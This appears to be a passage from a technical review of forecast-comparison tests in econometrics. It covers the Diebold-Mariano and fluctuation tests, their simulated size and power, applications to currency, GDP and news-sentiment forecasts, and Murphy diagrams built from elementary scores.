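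Iacone and colleagues looked at weaker correlation in the later version of their study, published in *The Econometrics Journal* in January 2026. They drew 10,000 samples of 80 normally distributed loss differences and used a bandwidth of 3. The table shows how often each test rejected when the forecasts were equally good.

| Correlation between neighbouring dates | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation, $\mu = 0.1$ | Fluctuation, $\mu = 0.3$ |
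|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 7.2% | 14.5% |

Using a bandwidth of 8 with adjusted critical values reduced the Diebold-Mariano test's rejection rate in the last row to 7.0%. No such critical values exist for the fluctuation test.

Iacone and colleagues were surprised that the longer window did worse, because Giacomini and Rossi had found the reverse. The longer window probably did worse partly because eight dates are too few for persistence to have its full effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the scaled sum has a variance 2.50 times the ordinary variance over a window of 8 dates and 2.83 times over a window of 24. With a bandwidth of 3, the expected variance estimate is about 1.83 times the ordinary variance for both windows, so the statistic is about 17% too large for the short window and 24% too large for the long one.

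The shape of the noise also matters. Differences between squared errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution, and this mainly affects short windows. Demetrescu and colleagues used squared errors. When their forecasters fitted models by least squares, short windows with fixed-share critical values gave more false alarms than long ones, as in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations. So neither short nor long windows have better size in general.

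### False alarms from estimated models

Demetrescu and colleagues drew 2,500 samples for each of several designs, with evaluation samples of 50 to 400 dates and between 50 and 500 earlier observations for fitting the models. They updated the model estimates as new data arrived and estimated the long-run variance with the default method of a standard R package. They compared the Diebold-Mariano test with three versions of the fluctuation test. One had a window share of 0.4. The other two used the rule-of-thumb window, which has 3 to 14 dates in these samples, and differed only in whether the critical value came from the fixed-share theory or the shrinking-window theory.

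In the first design, two predictors are equally correlated with the outcome, and each forecaster fits a least-squares regression on one of them. In the second, each predictor is correlated with the error in its own regression, so the forecasters use instrumental variables, which use only the part of the predictor unrelated to that error. In the third, one forecaster uses lasso and the other uses ridge regression, each with ten lags of a useful predictor and ten lags of a useless one. The forecasting models are meant to be equally good in all three designs, so the table shows false alarms. $R$ is the number of observations before the first forecast.

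| Estimation method | $R$ | $T$ | Diebold-Mariano | $\mu = 0.4$ | Short window, fixed-share value | Short window, shrinking-window value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 200 | 200 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| Least squares | 50 | 300 | 4.6% | 3.3% | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| Instrumental variables | 200 | 200 | 37.3% | 27.4% | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Instrumental variables | 50 | 300 | 45.2% | 44.7% | 28.4% | 18.9% |
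| Lasso against ridge | 200 | 200 | 18.2% | 9.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Lasso against ridge | 50 | 300 | 27.6% | 17.2% | 24.1% | 15.9% |

Estimation error does little harm with least squares, as the theory predicts. With instrumental variables, the Diebold-Mariano test gives a false alarm more than a third of the time, even when there are as many observations for fitting as for evaluation. When Demetrescu and colleagues replaced the estimated coefficients with the true ones, the excess false alarms disappeared or became much smaller, which confirms that estimation error caused them. The shrinking-window test does best here, but its false alarm rate of 18.9% is still nearly four times the intended rate. The test is robust to estimation error only in large samples, and 50 observations for fitting are too few.

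The lasso and ridge results are harder to interpret than the instrumental-variables results. The two instrumental-variables forecasters are symmetric, so neither their models nor their methods differ in accuracy, and any rejection is false. Lasso and ridge, however, may lose different amounts of accuracy when they are fitted to the same number of observations. Some of the Diebold-Mariano test's rejections could then be correct about the forecasting methods and false only about the models.

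Demetrescu and colleagues also tried a 2024 test by Lan and colleagues, which takes the maximum over randomly drawn subsamples instead of consecutive windows. Its false-alarm rates were similar to those of the shrinking-window test with instrumental variables, shrinkage or both long and short records, but it had little power to detect temporary differences.

### False alarms from a change in volatility

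To study volatility, Demetrescu and colleagues returned to the least-squares design and multiplied the variances and covariances of all the shocks by five for the last 20% of the evaluation sample. The two predictors remained equally good. The variance of the loss differences rises about 25-fold in that stretch, so by the same calculation as before, the statistic for a window there has a standard deviation of about 2.1 instead of 1.

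Without a correction, the short-window fluctuation test rejected about 34% of the time with 50 dates and up to 75% with 400. The rate probably rose because a longer noisy series contains more separate short windows, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The reported results for the uncorrected test cover only short windows, so they don't show how often it would reject with a window share of 0.3.

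Dividing each loss difference by an estimate of its local volatility removed most of the excess false alarms in long samples. With 400 dates, the false-alarm rate fell to 6–8% with the fixed-share critical value and 4–5% with the shrinking-window one. With 50 dates, the rate was still 12–16%. When the variance instead fell to a fifth of its earlier level after 40% of the sample, the uncorrected rates ranged from 26% to 58%. The Diebold-Mariano test needed no correction in either case because its rates stayed between 3% and 6.4%.

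### Power when a regression coefficient changes sign

For power, Martins and Perron reran Giacomini and Rossi's experiment using the original code, with some errors corrected. The outcome depends on a predictor $x_t$ whose coefficient changes once:

$$y_t = \left(-\beta + \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\right)x_t + \varepsilon_t \ \text{ before the break}, \qquad y_t = \left(\beta + \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\right)x_t + \varepsilon_t \ \text{ after it}.$$

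Forecast 1 is always zero, and forecast 2 multiplies $x_t$ by a coefficient estimated on the latest $R$ observations. When $\beta = 0$, the small remaining coefficient makes the predictor improve forecast 2 by roughly as much as estimation error worsens it, so the two forecasts are about equally accurate. The break grows with $\beta$.

Giacomini and Rossi used values of $\beta$ up to 1. Martins and Perron used values up to 10 and replaced the ordinary variance with a full-sample HAC estimate, using Andrews's bandwidth. They do not state the sample size or the number of replications. The table gives the fluctuation test's highest power across all break sizes.

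| Position of the break in the evaluation sample | $\mu = 0.3$ | $\mu = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| One third | about 90% | about 37% |
| Two thirds | about 85%, falling to 70% for larger breaks | about 15% |

The power of the one-time reversal test peaked at 55–60% for the early break and just below 100% for the late one. The sup-Wald test also failed to reach full power for the early break but did well for the late one. Only the UDmax test, which allows for several breaks, approached 100% quickly in every case.

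A closer look at the design helps to explain this pattern, because relative accuracy changes more than once even though the coefficient does not. Let $w$ be the share of the estimation window that comes from after the break. Leaving out estimation noise and the small $1/\sqrt R$ term, forecast 2 uses a coefficient of about $(2w-1)\beta$ when the true one is $\beta$. The expected loss difference is

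$$\beta^2\sigma_x^2\left[1 - 4(1-w)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the predictor. In units of $\beta^2\sigma_x^2$, forecast 2 has a lead of 1 before the break and a deficit of 3 just after it, when it is still using the old sign. It draws level once half of the estimation window is new, and then regains its lead of 1. If the break comes early, there may be time for the whole recovery, and the record then contains a temporary slump. The sup-Wald test looks for a single change, so it is poorly suited to this. If the break comes late, the sample may end before forecast 2 recovers, which looks more like one lasting change.

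With a window share of 0.7, the test's power depends heavily on where the break falls. Martins and Perron also ran the test on losses with Clark and West's adjustment, which removes the expected increase in loss from estimating a coefficient whose true value is zero. With $\mu = 0.3$, the highest power was between 85% and 90% for breaks at one third, one half and two thirds of the sample. With $\mu = 0.7$, it was essentially zero for the earliest break, at most 25% for the middle one and nearly 100% for the latest.

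These results show how much power the test loses with a HAC estimate, but they do not show that Giacomini and Rossi used the wrong variance in their own experiment. The noise in this design is nearly uncorrelated when $\beta = 0$, so an estimate without lags gives the test about the right size, but an analyst cannot count on that with real data.

### Leads of different lengths

In the first version of their study, from 2024, Iacone and colleagues compared leads that last for the whole sample, for 20 dates and for one date. Two forecasters predict an outcome from the same factor, which each observes with measurement noise. They are equally accurate when their noise variances are equal, and forecaster 2 gets worse when its noise variance rises. Each of the 10,000 samples had 80 scored forecasts from regressions on the latest 20 observations. The fluctuation test had a window share of 0.3, or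 24 dates, and both tests used a HAC estimate with a bandwidth of 2.

| Noise variance of forecaster 2 | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as forecaster 1 | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Doubled at all 80 dates | 92.5% | 65.8% |
| Quadrupled at all 80 dates | 100% | 98.6% |
| Doubled at the last 20 dates | 16.0% | 24.9% |
| Quadrupled at the last 20 dates | 54.7% | 88.4% |
| Quadrupled at the last date | 4.7% | 3.4% |

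The Diebold-Mariano test is better at detecting a constant difference, while the fluctuation test is better at detecting one that lasts 20 dates. Demetrescu and colleagues also found that the Diebold-Mariano test was the most powerful when one predictor was better throughout.

The shorter bandwidth used here and the shape of the difference both help reconcile the detection rate of 88% with Martins and Perron's results. Suppose one forecast leads by $\Delta$ in the last 20 of 80 dates, with $\Delta$ so large that the noise is negligible. The best window of 24 dates has a sum of $20\Delta$. Its statistic is about 6.8 with a bandwidth of 2 and about 4.4 with a bandwidth of 5, so the test would reject either way. In the earlier example of a reversal at mid-sample, the limit with a bandwidth of 5 was only 2.51. The statistic is larger here because a lead in a quarter of the sample adds much less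 to the variance estimate than two opposite leads that fill the whole sample, and because the window is close to the episode in length.

### Differences on one date or a few

Neither test detects a difference on a single date. Iacone and colleagues recommend Andrews's test (the S test) and the MAX procedure for this case.

The S test, which dates from 2003, needs a date the analyst suspects in advance. Suppose it is the last of 80. The test statistic is the squared gap between that date's loss difference and the overall mean:

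$$S = (d_{80} - \bar d)^2.$$

For each of the 79 ordinary dates, the analyst computes the squared gap between its loss difference and the mean of the other 78. The test rejects at the 5% level if $S$ exceeds the 95th percentile of those 79 values. A standard regression test would rely on an average being approximately normal, which cannot be assumed when there is only one observation to average. The S test instead uses the ordinary dates to estimate how large a gap chance alone can produce. This requires the ordinary loss differences to have the same distribution throughout, a condition that a change in volatility would violate.

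If the suspected episode lasts three dates, the analyst can add up the three deviations, square the sum and compare the result with the same quantity for runs of three ordinary dates. Andrews also suggested adjusting for serial correlation, using a covariance matrix estimated from the whole sample. In the 2024 simulations, this adjustment made the test worse at detecting large shocks, because the shocks inflated the estimated covariances. The adjusted test detected 78% of shocks of one size and only 72% of larger ones, while the simple version detected 94% and 99%. Estimating the covariances from the ordinary dates alone avoided this problem.

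The MAX procedure, from a 2021 paper by Harvey and colleagues, does not require an exact date. It signals instability if the largest $d_t^2$ falls in the monitoring period, so the split between training and monitoring dates determines the size of the test. Iacone and colleagues used 76 training dates and 4 monitoring dates, as in the earlier example, for a size of 5%. Monitoring 12 dates at the same size would require 228 training dates.

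When forecaster 2's noise variance quadrupled on the last date, the S test rejected 43% of the time and the MAX procedure 34%. When the variance rose eightfold, the rates were 67% and 61%. The S test has an advantage because it is applied at the known date of the change, and because its statistic only has to exceed the 95th percentile of the ordinary values, not the largest of them.

Neither procedure can replace a test of equal accuracy. When forecaster 2 was worse at every date, both rejected only about 5% of the time, since no date stood out. Both are also sensitive to volatility. Raising the noise variance makes forecaster 2's loss more variable as well as larger on average, so some of these rejections may reflect only the greater variability on that date. When the noise variance was instead cut to a tenth on the last date, forecaster 2 was more accurate, but the S test rejected only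 2.4% of the time.

The later version of the study adds a shock directly to the loss differences, which separates a shift in the mean from a change in the noise. The noise is uncorrelated, with a variance of 1.8. With a shock of 5.2 on one date, nearly four standard deviations, the S test rejected 96% of the time and the MAX procedure 88%, while the Diebold-Mariano and fluctuation tests rejected less than 5% of the time. The next table combines a shock of 52 with a constant lead of 0.65 for the same forecast. Iacone and colleagues found a shock of roughly that size when they compared forecasts of US output around the Covid recession.

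| Constant lead | Shock | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation, $\mu = 0.1$ | Fluctuation, $\mu = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | None | 98.8% | 55.3% | 88.8% |
| None | 52 on one date | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 52 on one date | 31.9% | 54.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 52 on three dates | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the better forecast did exceptionally well on a single date, the power of the longer-window test fell from 89% to almost zero. The shorter-window test was much less affected, and it always rejected with a three-date shock. Those rejections are evidence only about the three dates, because the test rejected just as often when neither forecast had a constant lead. The S test and the MAX procedure rejected in every sample with a shock of this size.

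### Short episodes with estimated forecasts

Demetrescu and colleagues tested power in their least-squares design, where estimation error does not favour one test over another. One of the two predictors loses its correlation with the outcome for part of the evaluation sample, so the other forecast is better during that time. In the last row of the table, each forecast is better for a time, at opposite ends of the sample. There were 200 observations before the first forecast.

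| Period of unequal accuracy | $T$ | Diebold-Mariano | $\mu = 0.4$ | Short window, fixed-share value | Short window, shrinking-window value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 dates | 200 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Last 40 dates | 400 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 33.2% | 23.8% |
| Last 80 dates | 400 | 37.0% | 38.6% | 49.8% | 37.4% |
| First 40 and last 40, opposite leads | 400 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 46.0% | 34.2% |

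Short windows help most when one forecast leads only briefly or when the two forecasts' leads cancel out. Once the lead lasts for 80 dates, the shrinking-window test has no advantage over the Diebold-Mariano test. The fixed-share critical value seems to give more power than the shrinking-window one, but it also gives more false alarms. With 400 dates and equally good forecasts, the false alarm rates were 13.6% and 7.9%, respectively. Demetrescu and colleagues consider the two versions about equally good after allowing for this difference.

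The window share of 0.4 performs poorly here, although 0.3 did well for Iacone and colleagues, whose 24-date window closely matched their 20-date episode. With 400 dates, a share of 0.4 means a 160-date window, and the expected statistic for a 40-date lead is then only half what it would be with a 40-date window.

Even the better tests usually miss these differences. If the 200 dates in the first row were quarters, they would cover 50 years, and the shrinking-window test would detect a lead confined to the last five years only 12% of the time. It rejects 5.8% of the time even when there is no lead.

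## What the test found in real forecast records

With real forecasts, unlike simulated ones, nobody knows whether a rejection is correct. For the same comparison, the test may or may not reject depending on the variance estimate or on whether the record includes three unusual quarters.

### The pound and the mark

Giacomini and Rossi first applied the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the British pound and the German mark against the US dollar. One set came from uncovered interest parity, the theory that a currency with a higher interest rate loses enough value to cancel the extra interest. If British interest rates are 3 percentage points above American ones, the theory implies that the pound will fall by about 3% a year, or 0.25% a month. The other set came from a random walk. The loss was the squared error one month ahead, and a positive statistic favours interest parity.

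The test was run on the ordinary loss differences, which compare the forecasts as made, and on loss differences with Clark and West's adjustment, which compare the underlying models. The adjusted version was significant for both currencies.

Martins and Perron repeated the analysis with a different denominator. Giacomini and Rossi had estimated the variance with no lags and, contrary to their own formula, separately in each window. Martins and Perron used a single HAC estimate from the full sample and chose the bandwidth by Andrews's method. The table shows their results for two-sided tests at the 5% level.

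| Test | Mark | Pound, ordinary losses | Pound, adjusted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation | Not significant | Barely significant, favours random walk | Barely significant, favours interest parity |
| One-time reversal | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Sup-Wald and UDmax | Not significant | Not significant | Significant at 1% |

The result for the mark disappeared entirely. The reanalysis both added lags and switched to a full-sample variance, so we can't tell which change was responsible. If it was the lags, the original result may have been a false alarm caused by serial correlation. If it was the variance, noisy months elsewhere in the record may be hiding a real lead.

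The opposite signs for the pound do not necessarily contradict each other. The adjustment offsets estimation error by adding the square of the interest-parity forecast to each month's loss difference, so it shifts the result in every window in favour of interest parity. However, both results are so close to the critical value that a slightly different bandwidth could make either one insignificant.

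The strongest evidence of a change comes from the sup-Wald and UDmax tests on the adjusted losses for the pound. The best single break is in September 1990, with a mean adjusted loss difference of 0.0002 before it and −0.00004 after it, so interest parity did better than the random walk at first and worse later. But when Martins and Perron tested the earlier period on its own, the t statistic was only 0.33. They concluded that interest parity was not significantly better in any part of the record.

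These figures are hard to reconcile. If the earlier mean is 0.33 standard errors from zero, the difference between the two means is at most about 0.4 standard errors, because it is only a fifth larger than the earlier mean. The sup-Wald statistic at that date should be roughly the square of this, about 0.16, but significance at the 1% level requires 6.63 even for a break date chosen in advance. Either the two tests used variance estimates that differ by a factor of more than 30, or one of the published numbers is wrong. Martins and Perron do not comment on the discrepancy, and until someone explains it, the highly significant break is not much more reliable than the other results for the pound.

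The date agrees with Rossi's later comparison, in which interest parity seemed to do better until the end of 1990, although the average difference was not significant. This agreement is only weak support because both studies cover largely the same history.

### Three quarters of 2020

Iacone and colleagues compared the median estimate of current-quarter US nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no growth. Nominal GDP includes inflation and nearly always rises, so the no-growth forecast was too low in almost every quarter outside the recession of 2008–09. A test that fails to find the survey better is therefore almost certainly missing a real difference.

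The loss was the squared error in quarterly growth, and the record began in the first quarter of 2000. Iacone and colleagues estimated the long-run variance from the full sample with a bandwidth of 2, and used a window share of 0.3, which gives a 24-quarter window. The loss difference is the survey's loss minus the benchmark's, so negative values favour the survey.

| | To the end of 2019 | To the third quarter of 2020 |
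|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, survey | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Mean squared error, no growth | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| Ratio | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic | −7.27 | −1.92 |
| Lowest fluctuation statistic | −5.83 | −2.49 |
| Highest fluctuation statistic | −2.04 | −0.21 |

(Iacone and colleagues label the errors as root mean squared errors, but the numbers agree with their test statistics only if they are mean squared errors.)

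The critical values are 2.032 for the Diebold-Mariano test, after a correction for error in the variance estimate, and 3.012 for the fluctuation test. On data up to 2019, both tests easily reject equal accuracy. The survey was more accurate than the benchmark in every window, so the fluctuation test adds little to the comparison of average accuracy. Neither test rejects when three more quarters are added, even though the survey did far better than the benchmark in those quarters.

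In the table, the survey's average lead grew from 1.29 to 3.18. Multiplying by $\sqrt T$ gives numerators of 11.5 and 29.0, and dividing each numerator by its Diebold-Mariano statistic gives the estimated long-run standard deviation, which rose from about 1.6 to 15.1. The statistic fell because the numerator became 2.5 times as large while the standard deviation became 9.5 times as large. This is close to the theoretical case of a single extreme date, in which the shock dominates both the numerator and the standard deviation.

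The larger denominator also shrinks the statistics for windows that contain no data from 2020. The statistic of −5.83 becomes about −0.61, although none of the 24 loss differences in its window has changed. The new minimum of −2.49 must therefore come from a window that includes the pandemic. In a plot of the path, the survey would appear barely better than the benchmark for twenty years and then improve in 2020, but its advantage in those twenty years looks small only because of the larger denominator.

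This case shows why Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to evaluate such periods separately. The S test and the MAX procedure both confirmed that 2020 was exceptional. The largest absolute loss difference in those three quarters was 96.8, compared with 6.0 in the preceding twenty years.

Their advice restores a sensible result for 2000–2019 but discards considerable information. Over the whole record, the survey's squared errors total about 264 less than the benchmark's. The three 2020 quarters account for about 161 of that, or 61%. Leaving them out removes most of the survey's measured advantage, and the separate tests do not make up for it. They establish that the loss differences in 2020 were unlike the earlier ones, but three quarters from one crisis are weak evidence of how the survey would do in another.

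How the analyst chooses the excluded dates also matters. Dropping the quarters with the largest loss differences can remove evidence for a conclusion the analyst doesn't want. A safer method would be to define the crisis by something other than the forecasts, such as official recession dates, and to report the average loss difference for both the crisis and the remaining quarters. In this example, the exclusion doesn't change which forecast is more accurate, since the survey has the lower average loss in both periods.

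### Professional forecasters since 1968

In 2026, Demetrescu and colleagues used the same survey for a much larger set of comparisons, with data up to February of that year. They compared its forecasts of real GDP, consumer price inflation, the unemployment rate and housing starts with four mechanical forecasts. One predicts no change, and two are autoregressions, which predict a variable from its own past values. The fourth, available only for unemployment and housing starts, is an autoregression that also uses monthly data.

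They compared every pair of these five forecasts at horizons of one to five quarters, scoring each forecast by its squared error against five successive versions of the official figures. This would give 1,000 comparisons, but only about 780 are usable because some forecasts do not exist and the two plain autoregressions are identical at the shortest horizon. The evaluation samples have between 124 and 227 quarters, so the rule of thumb for a shrinking window share gives windows of 6 quarters for inflation and 9 or 10 for the other variables. For contrast, they also ran the fluctuation test with a window share of 0.4, which averages over about 90 quarters, or more than 22 years, in the longest samples. They used a full-sample variance in one set of tests and standardised the loss differences by local volatility in another.

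The next table gives the survey's average results at the shortest horizon, measured against the first version of the official figures. A lead is the rival's mean squared error minus the survey's. The units differ between variables, so only the test statistics are comparable across rows.

| Variable | Quarters | Lead over no change | Diebold-Mariano statistic | Lead over autoregression | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
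|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 124 | 4.83 | 2.1 | 4.07 | 2.2 |
| Housing starts | 217 | 0.0097 | 4.2 | 0.0115 | 3.8 |
| Real GDP | 225 | 31.36 | 1.1 | 19.66 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment | 227 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 2.08 | 0.9 |

(These statistics treat the spreads that Demetrescu and colleagues print beside the averages as standard errors. They label them as long-run standard deviations, but in that case every average result in the table would be overwhelming, which contradicts their own account.)

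The survey has the lower average error in every row, but the advantage is not significant for GDP or unemployment. Across all the comparisons, Demetrescu and colleagues found small p-values mainly with the short-window tests. The Diebold-Mariano test and the long-window fluctuation test mostly gave p-values too large to be significant at the usual levels. The researchers conclude that one forecast's advantage over another is typically temporary. The clearest evidence favours the survey over the no-change forecast, mostly at short horizons.

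The plotted loss differences suggest that most of the survey's advantage for housing starts comes from the recessions around the oil crises and from the pandemic, with the methods performing about equally well the rest of the time. They also suggest that the survey adjusted faster in 2020 for GDP and unemployment. For inflation, most of the evidence that the survey did better seems to come from the financial crisis that began in 2008, with a smaller contribution from the surge in prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

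A few quarters of 2020 could, however, produce much of the contrast between short and long windows. The four statistics for GDP and unemployment in the table lie between 0.9 and 1.3, close to the value of 1 that the statistic approaches when a single extreme date dominates the record. The corresponding limit for the fluctuation statistic is about 4.8 for a 10-quarter window in a sample of 227, which exceeds the threshold of 3.95. With a window share of 0.4, the limit is only 1.6, far below the critical value. One extreme quarter could therefore make the short-window test reject while the other two tests do not, even if the forecasts were equally good in every earlier recession.

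The arithmetic does not prove that this is what happened, because a moderate lead could also give a Diebold-Mariano statistic near 1. Demetrescu and colleagues do note that the jumps in GDP and unemployment inflate the variance estimate. The simplest check would be to repeat the tests on data up to 2019. If the short-window tests still rejected, the case for an advantage in recessions generally would be much stronger.

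The loss differences for housing starts were much more volatile before the mid-1980s than afterwards, so using a full-sample variance makes false alarms more likely in the earlier years, when the survey seems to have done best. For the other three variables, the tests that allow for changing volatility produced fewer small p-values than the ordinary tests, which Demetrescu and colleagues take as a sign that some of the ordinary rejections may be false. The average test shows the survey's advantage in forecasting housing starts, with statistics of about 4, so no local test is needed to detect it.

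If all 780 hypotheses were true and the tests had the right size, about 39 would still be rejected at the 5% level. These rejections would tend to occur together, because forecasts of the same variable at neighbouring horizons miss the same shocks. Demetrescu and colleagues show the distribution of p-values without correcting for this, so their results can be used to compare the tests but not to establish that any particular rejection is correct.

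### Economic news as a predictor

Newspapers might help forecasters most when the economy is changing faster than official statistics can record. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, examined this with 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers. Their program finds terms such as "economy" or "unemployment", identifies the words grammatically related to them, and scores those words as positive or negative. The scores produce six daily sentiment indicators, for the economy, the financial sector, inflation, manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment.

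The benchmark predicts each variable from its own past and three indices of economic and financial conditions, and the alternative adds one sentiment indicator. Barbaglia and colleagues scored the forecasts by squared error from 2002 to 2019, using only the data available when each forecast would have been made.

The first test averaged over the whole period and all horizons. Sentiment about the economy improved forecasts of employment (p = 0.008), and sentiment about the financial sector improved forecasts of inflation (p = 0.030). No indicator significantly improved forecasts of GDP. The best result for GDP came from averaging the forecasts based on all six indicators (p = 0.143).

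The fluctuation test gave more favourable results for GDP. Some indicators produced significantly better forecasts around 2004, during the Great Recession and in 2015–16, both one week and 32 weeks before the official release. Forecasts of the other variables also improved in these periods, though not every variable showed gains in all three. Barbaglia and colleagues concluded that news is valuable only at certain times.

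That conclusion is plausible, but the test was lenient. Barbaglia and colleagues used a one-sided 10% level and a window of about a tenth of the record, which is 8 quarters or 24 months in the text but 7 and 22 in the note under the plot. The simulations showed that windows this short tend to produce too many false alarms with squared errors. Six indicators, four variables and three horizons make 72 paths, and about seven of them would cross the critical value by chance even if news were useless and the test had the right size. In many cases only one or a few of the indicators were significant at a time. This could mean that different kinds of news matter in different episodes, as Barbaglia and colleagues suggest, but chance crossings would produce the same pattern.

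News may also help forecasts in a market under political stress. Consoli, Tiozzo Pezzoli and Tosetti (2022), in *Neural Forecasting of the Italian Sovereign Bond Market with Economic News*, used a neural network to forecast daily changes in the gap between Italian and German ten-year interest rates from March 2015 to August 2019. Adding news indicators to the usual interest-rate predictors improved the forecasts across the whole range of possible outcomes. The gap jumped in May 2018, when investors doubted that Italy could form a stable government. Most of the average gain could come from that episode, so an investor can't tell from the average whether news would help as much in a quiet year.

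### Why a lead appeared and whether it will return

Even a reliable rejection does not show why one forecast did better. The estimated break for the pound, for example, came in September 1990, a month before Germany reunified and Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which limited the pound's movements against other European currencies. Either event could have changed how exchange rates responded to interest rates, but the loss differences would look the same under both explanations, and might look much the same if neither event mattered. Finding a break in the model's coefficients would not identify the cause either, because, as Rossi showed, relative accuracy can change without one.

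Changing one ingredient of a forecast to see whether the gap closes is more informative. The unemployment forecasts of Demetrescu and colleagues come close to this. The survey's lead is 2.08 over the plain autoregression but only 0.08 over the version with monthly data, so adding the monthly figures removes 96% of the gap. This suggests that the professionals did better mainly because they had seen more recent data, not because they understood the economy better. For housing starts, the same change removes only 27% of the gap. The comparison still depends on which shocks happened to occur, and the pandemic, when a month-old figure was already far out of date, must have strongly influenced the unemployment result.

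Predicting which forecast will do better next is harder still, because the relevant sample size is the number of episodes, not the number of quarters. The United States has had eight recessions since the survey began in 1968. If the survey and a rival were equally likely to do better in each one, the survey would still do better in at least six of the eight about 14% of the time. The inflation record is shorter and covers only three recessions. A fluctuation test can show convincingly that the forecasts differed in accuracy during one of them without giving much reason to expect the same ranking in the next.

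Rankings have also reversed soon after they seemed clear. Rossi plots forecasts of US output growth three quarters ahead from the Federal Reserve and from the professional survey. Both underestimated the recession of 2007–09, the survey by more. The Federal Reserve then overestimated the recovery by more than the survey did, so anyone who had switched to its forecasts because of their better record in the crisis would have ended up with the less accurate ones. Goyal and Welch found a similar pattern in the stock market, where most models with a good record, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than the historical average return.

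If the survey is better in recessions and about as good as its rivals at other times, a forecaster can always use it without having to predict recessions. But a forecaster of the pound would have had to know in 1990 that the ranking was about to change. To test whether past windows help with that kind of choice, one could fix a rule in advance, such as always using the forecast that did better over the latest five years. One could then compare the rule's losses with each forecast's losses on data not used to choose the rule.

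## Murphy diagrams: comparing forecasts across loss functions

Every test so far uses a single series of loss differences, which requires the analyst to choose a loss function, usually squared error. A Murphy diagram shows whether the ranking of two forecasts depends on that choice by comparing their average losses under a family of loss functions. However, it averages over all dates, so it cannot show changes in relative accuracy over time.

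### Why the loss function can change the ranking

A loss function is consistent for the mean if reporting the mean of the outcome's distribution minimises expected loss. Squared error has this property, but absolute error does not, because the median minimises its expected value. The two loss functions can therefore rank two forecasts of the mean differently.

The squared error is not the only consistent loss, though. Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

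$$L(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x),$$

where $x$ is the forecast, $y$ is the outcome and $\phi$ is any convex function. Hyndman (2015), in *Murphy diagrams in R*, calls this an old result that is not well known. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives the squared error. Choosing $\phi(t) = -\log t$ gives $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$, a loss that is common in volatility forecasting and depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. Most of these losses penalise forecasts that are too high and too low differently, yet the mean is still the best forecast under all of them.

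A forecaster who knew the true mean would therefore come first under every consistent loss. For imperfect forecasts, Patton (2019) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that the ranking by squared error holds for every consistent loss if one forecaster has all the other's information, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can change, and in practice at least one nearly always fails.

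One of Patton's examples violates only the condition on information. The outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a local part that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a crisis part that is $-5$ with probability 5% and otherwise zero, and unpredictable noise with variance 1. In advance, forecaster 1 knows the local part and forecaster 2 knows the crisis part. Each reports the correct mean given that knowledge, so forecaster 1 predicts 0.75 or −1.25, and forecaster 2 predicts 0 or −5.

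Their mean squared errors are 2.19 and 2.00, so forecaster 2 is slightly better. Patton also ranks them by losses with $\phi(t)$ proportional to $e^{at}$, where a positive $a$ gives more weight to high values and a negative $a$ to low ones. Forecaster 2 ranks first when $a$ is below about 0.12, and forecaster 1 ranks first when it is above that.

Patton found the same sensitivity in forecasts of US inflation. By squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did best, followed by the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then the Michigan Survey of Consumers, a poll of households. The ranking changed under consistent losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

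### Building every consistent loss from elementary scores

Nobody can check infinitely many loss functions one by one. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, reduced the problem to a single line of thresholds. For each threshold $\theta$, they define an elementary score $S_\theta(x,y)$. It equals the distance $|y-\theta|$ if the threshold lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero if it does not. (A threshold equal to the lower of the two counts as between them, and one equal to the higher does not.) They show that every consistent loss is a weighted sum of these scores:

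$$L(x,y) = \int S_\theta(x,y)\,h(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad h(\theta) = \phi''(\theta) \ge 0.$$

(If $\phi$ has a kink, the weight at that threshold is a lump instead of a density.) When $\phi$ is smooth, the result follows from Taylor's theorem. For an outcome above the forecast,

$$\phi(y) = \phi(x) + \phi'(x)(y-x) + \int_x^y (y-\theta)\,\phi''(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Moving the first two terms on the right to the left side shows that Savage's loss equals the integral. The same argument works when the outcome is below the forecast. The weights cannot be negative because $\phi$ is convex.

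For the squared error, $\phi'' = 2$ everywhere, so all thresholds count equally. Take a forecast of 2% inflation and an outcome of 5%. The elementary score is 2 at a threshold of 3, 1 at a threshold of 4, and zero below 2 or from 5 upwards. Its integral is

$$\int_2^5 (5-\theta)\,d\theta = 4.5,$$

and twice that is 9, the squared error. Patton's exponential losses have weights proportional to $e^{a\theta}$, and the volatility loss has weights of $1/\theta^2$, so low thresholds dominate it.

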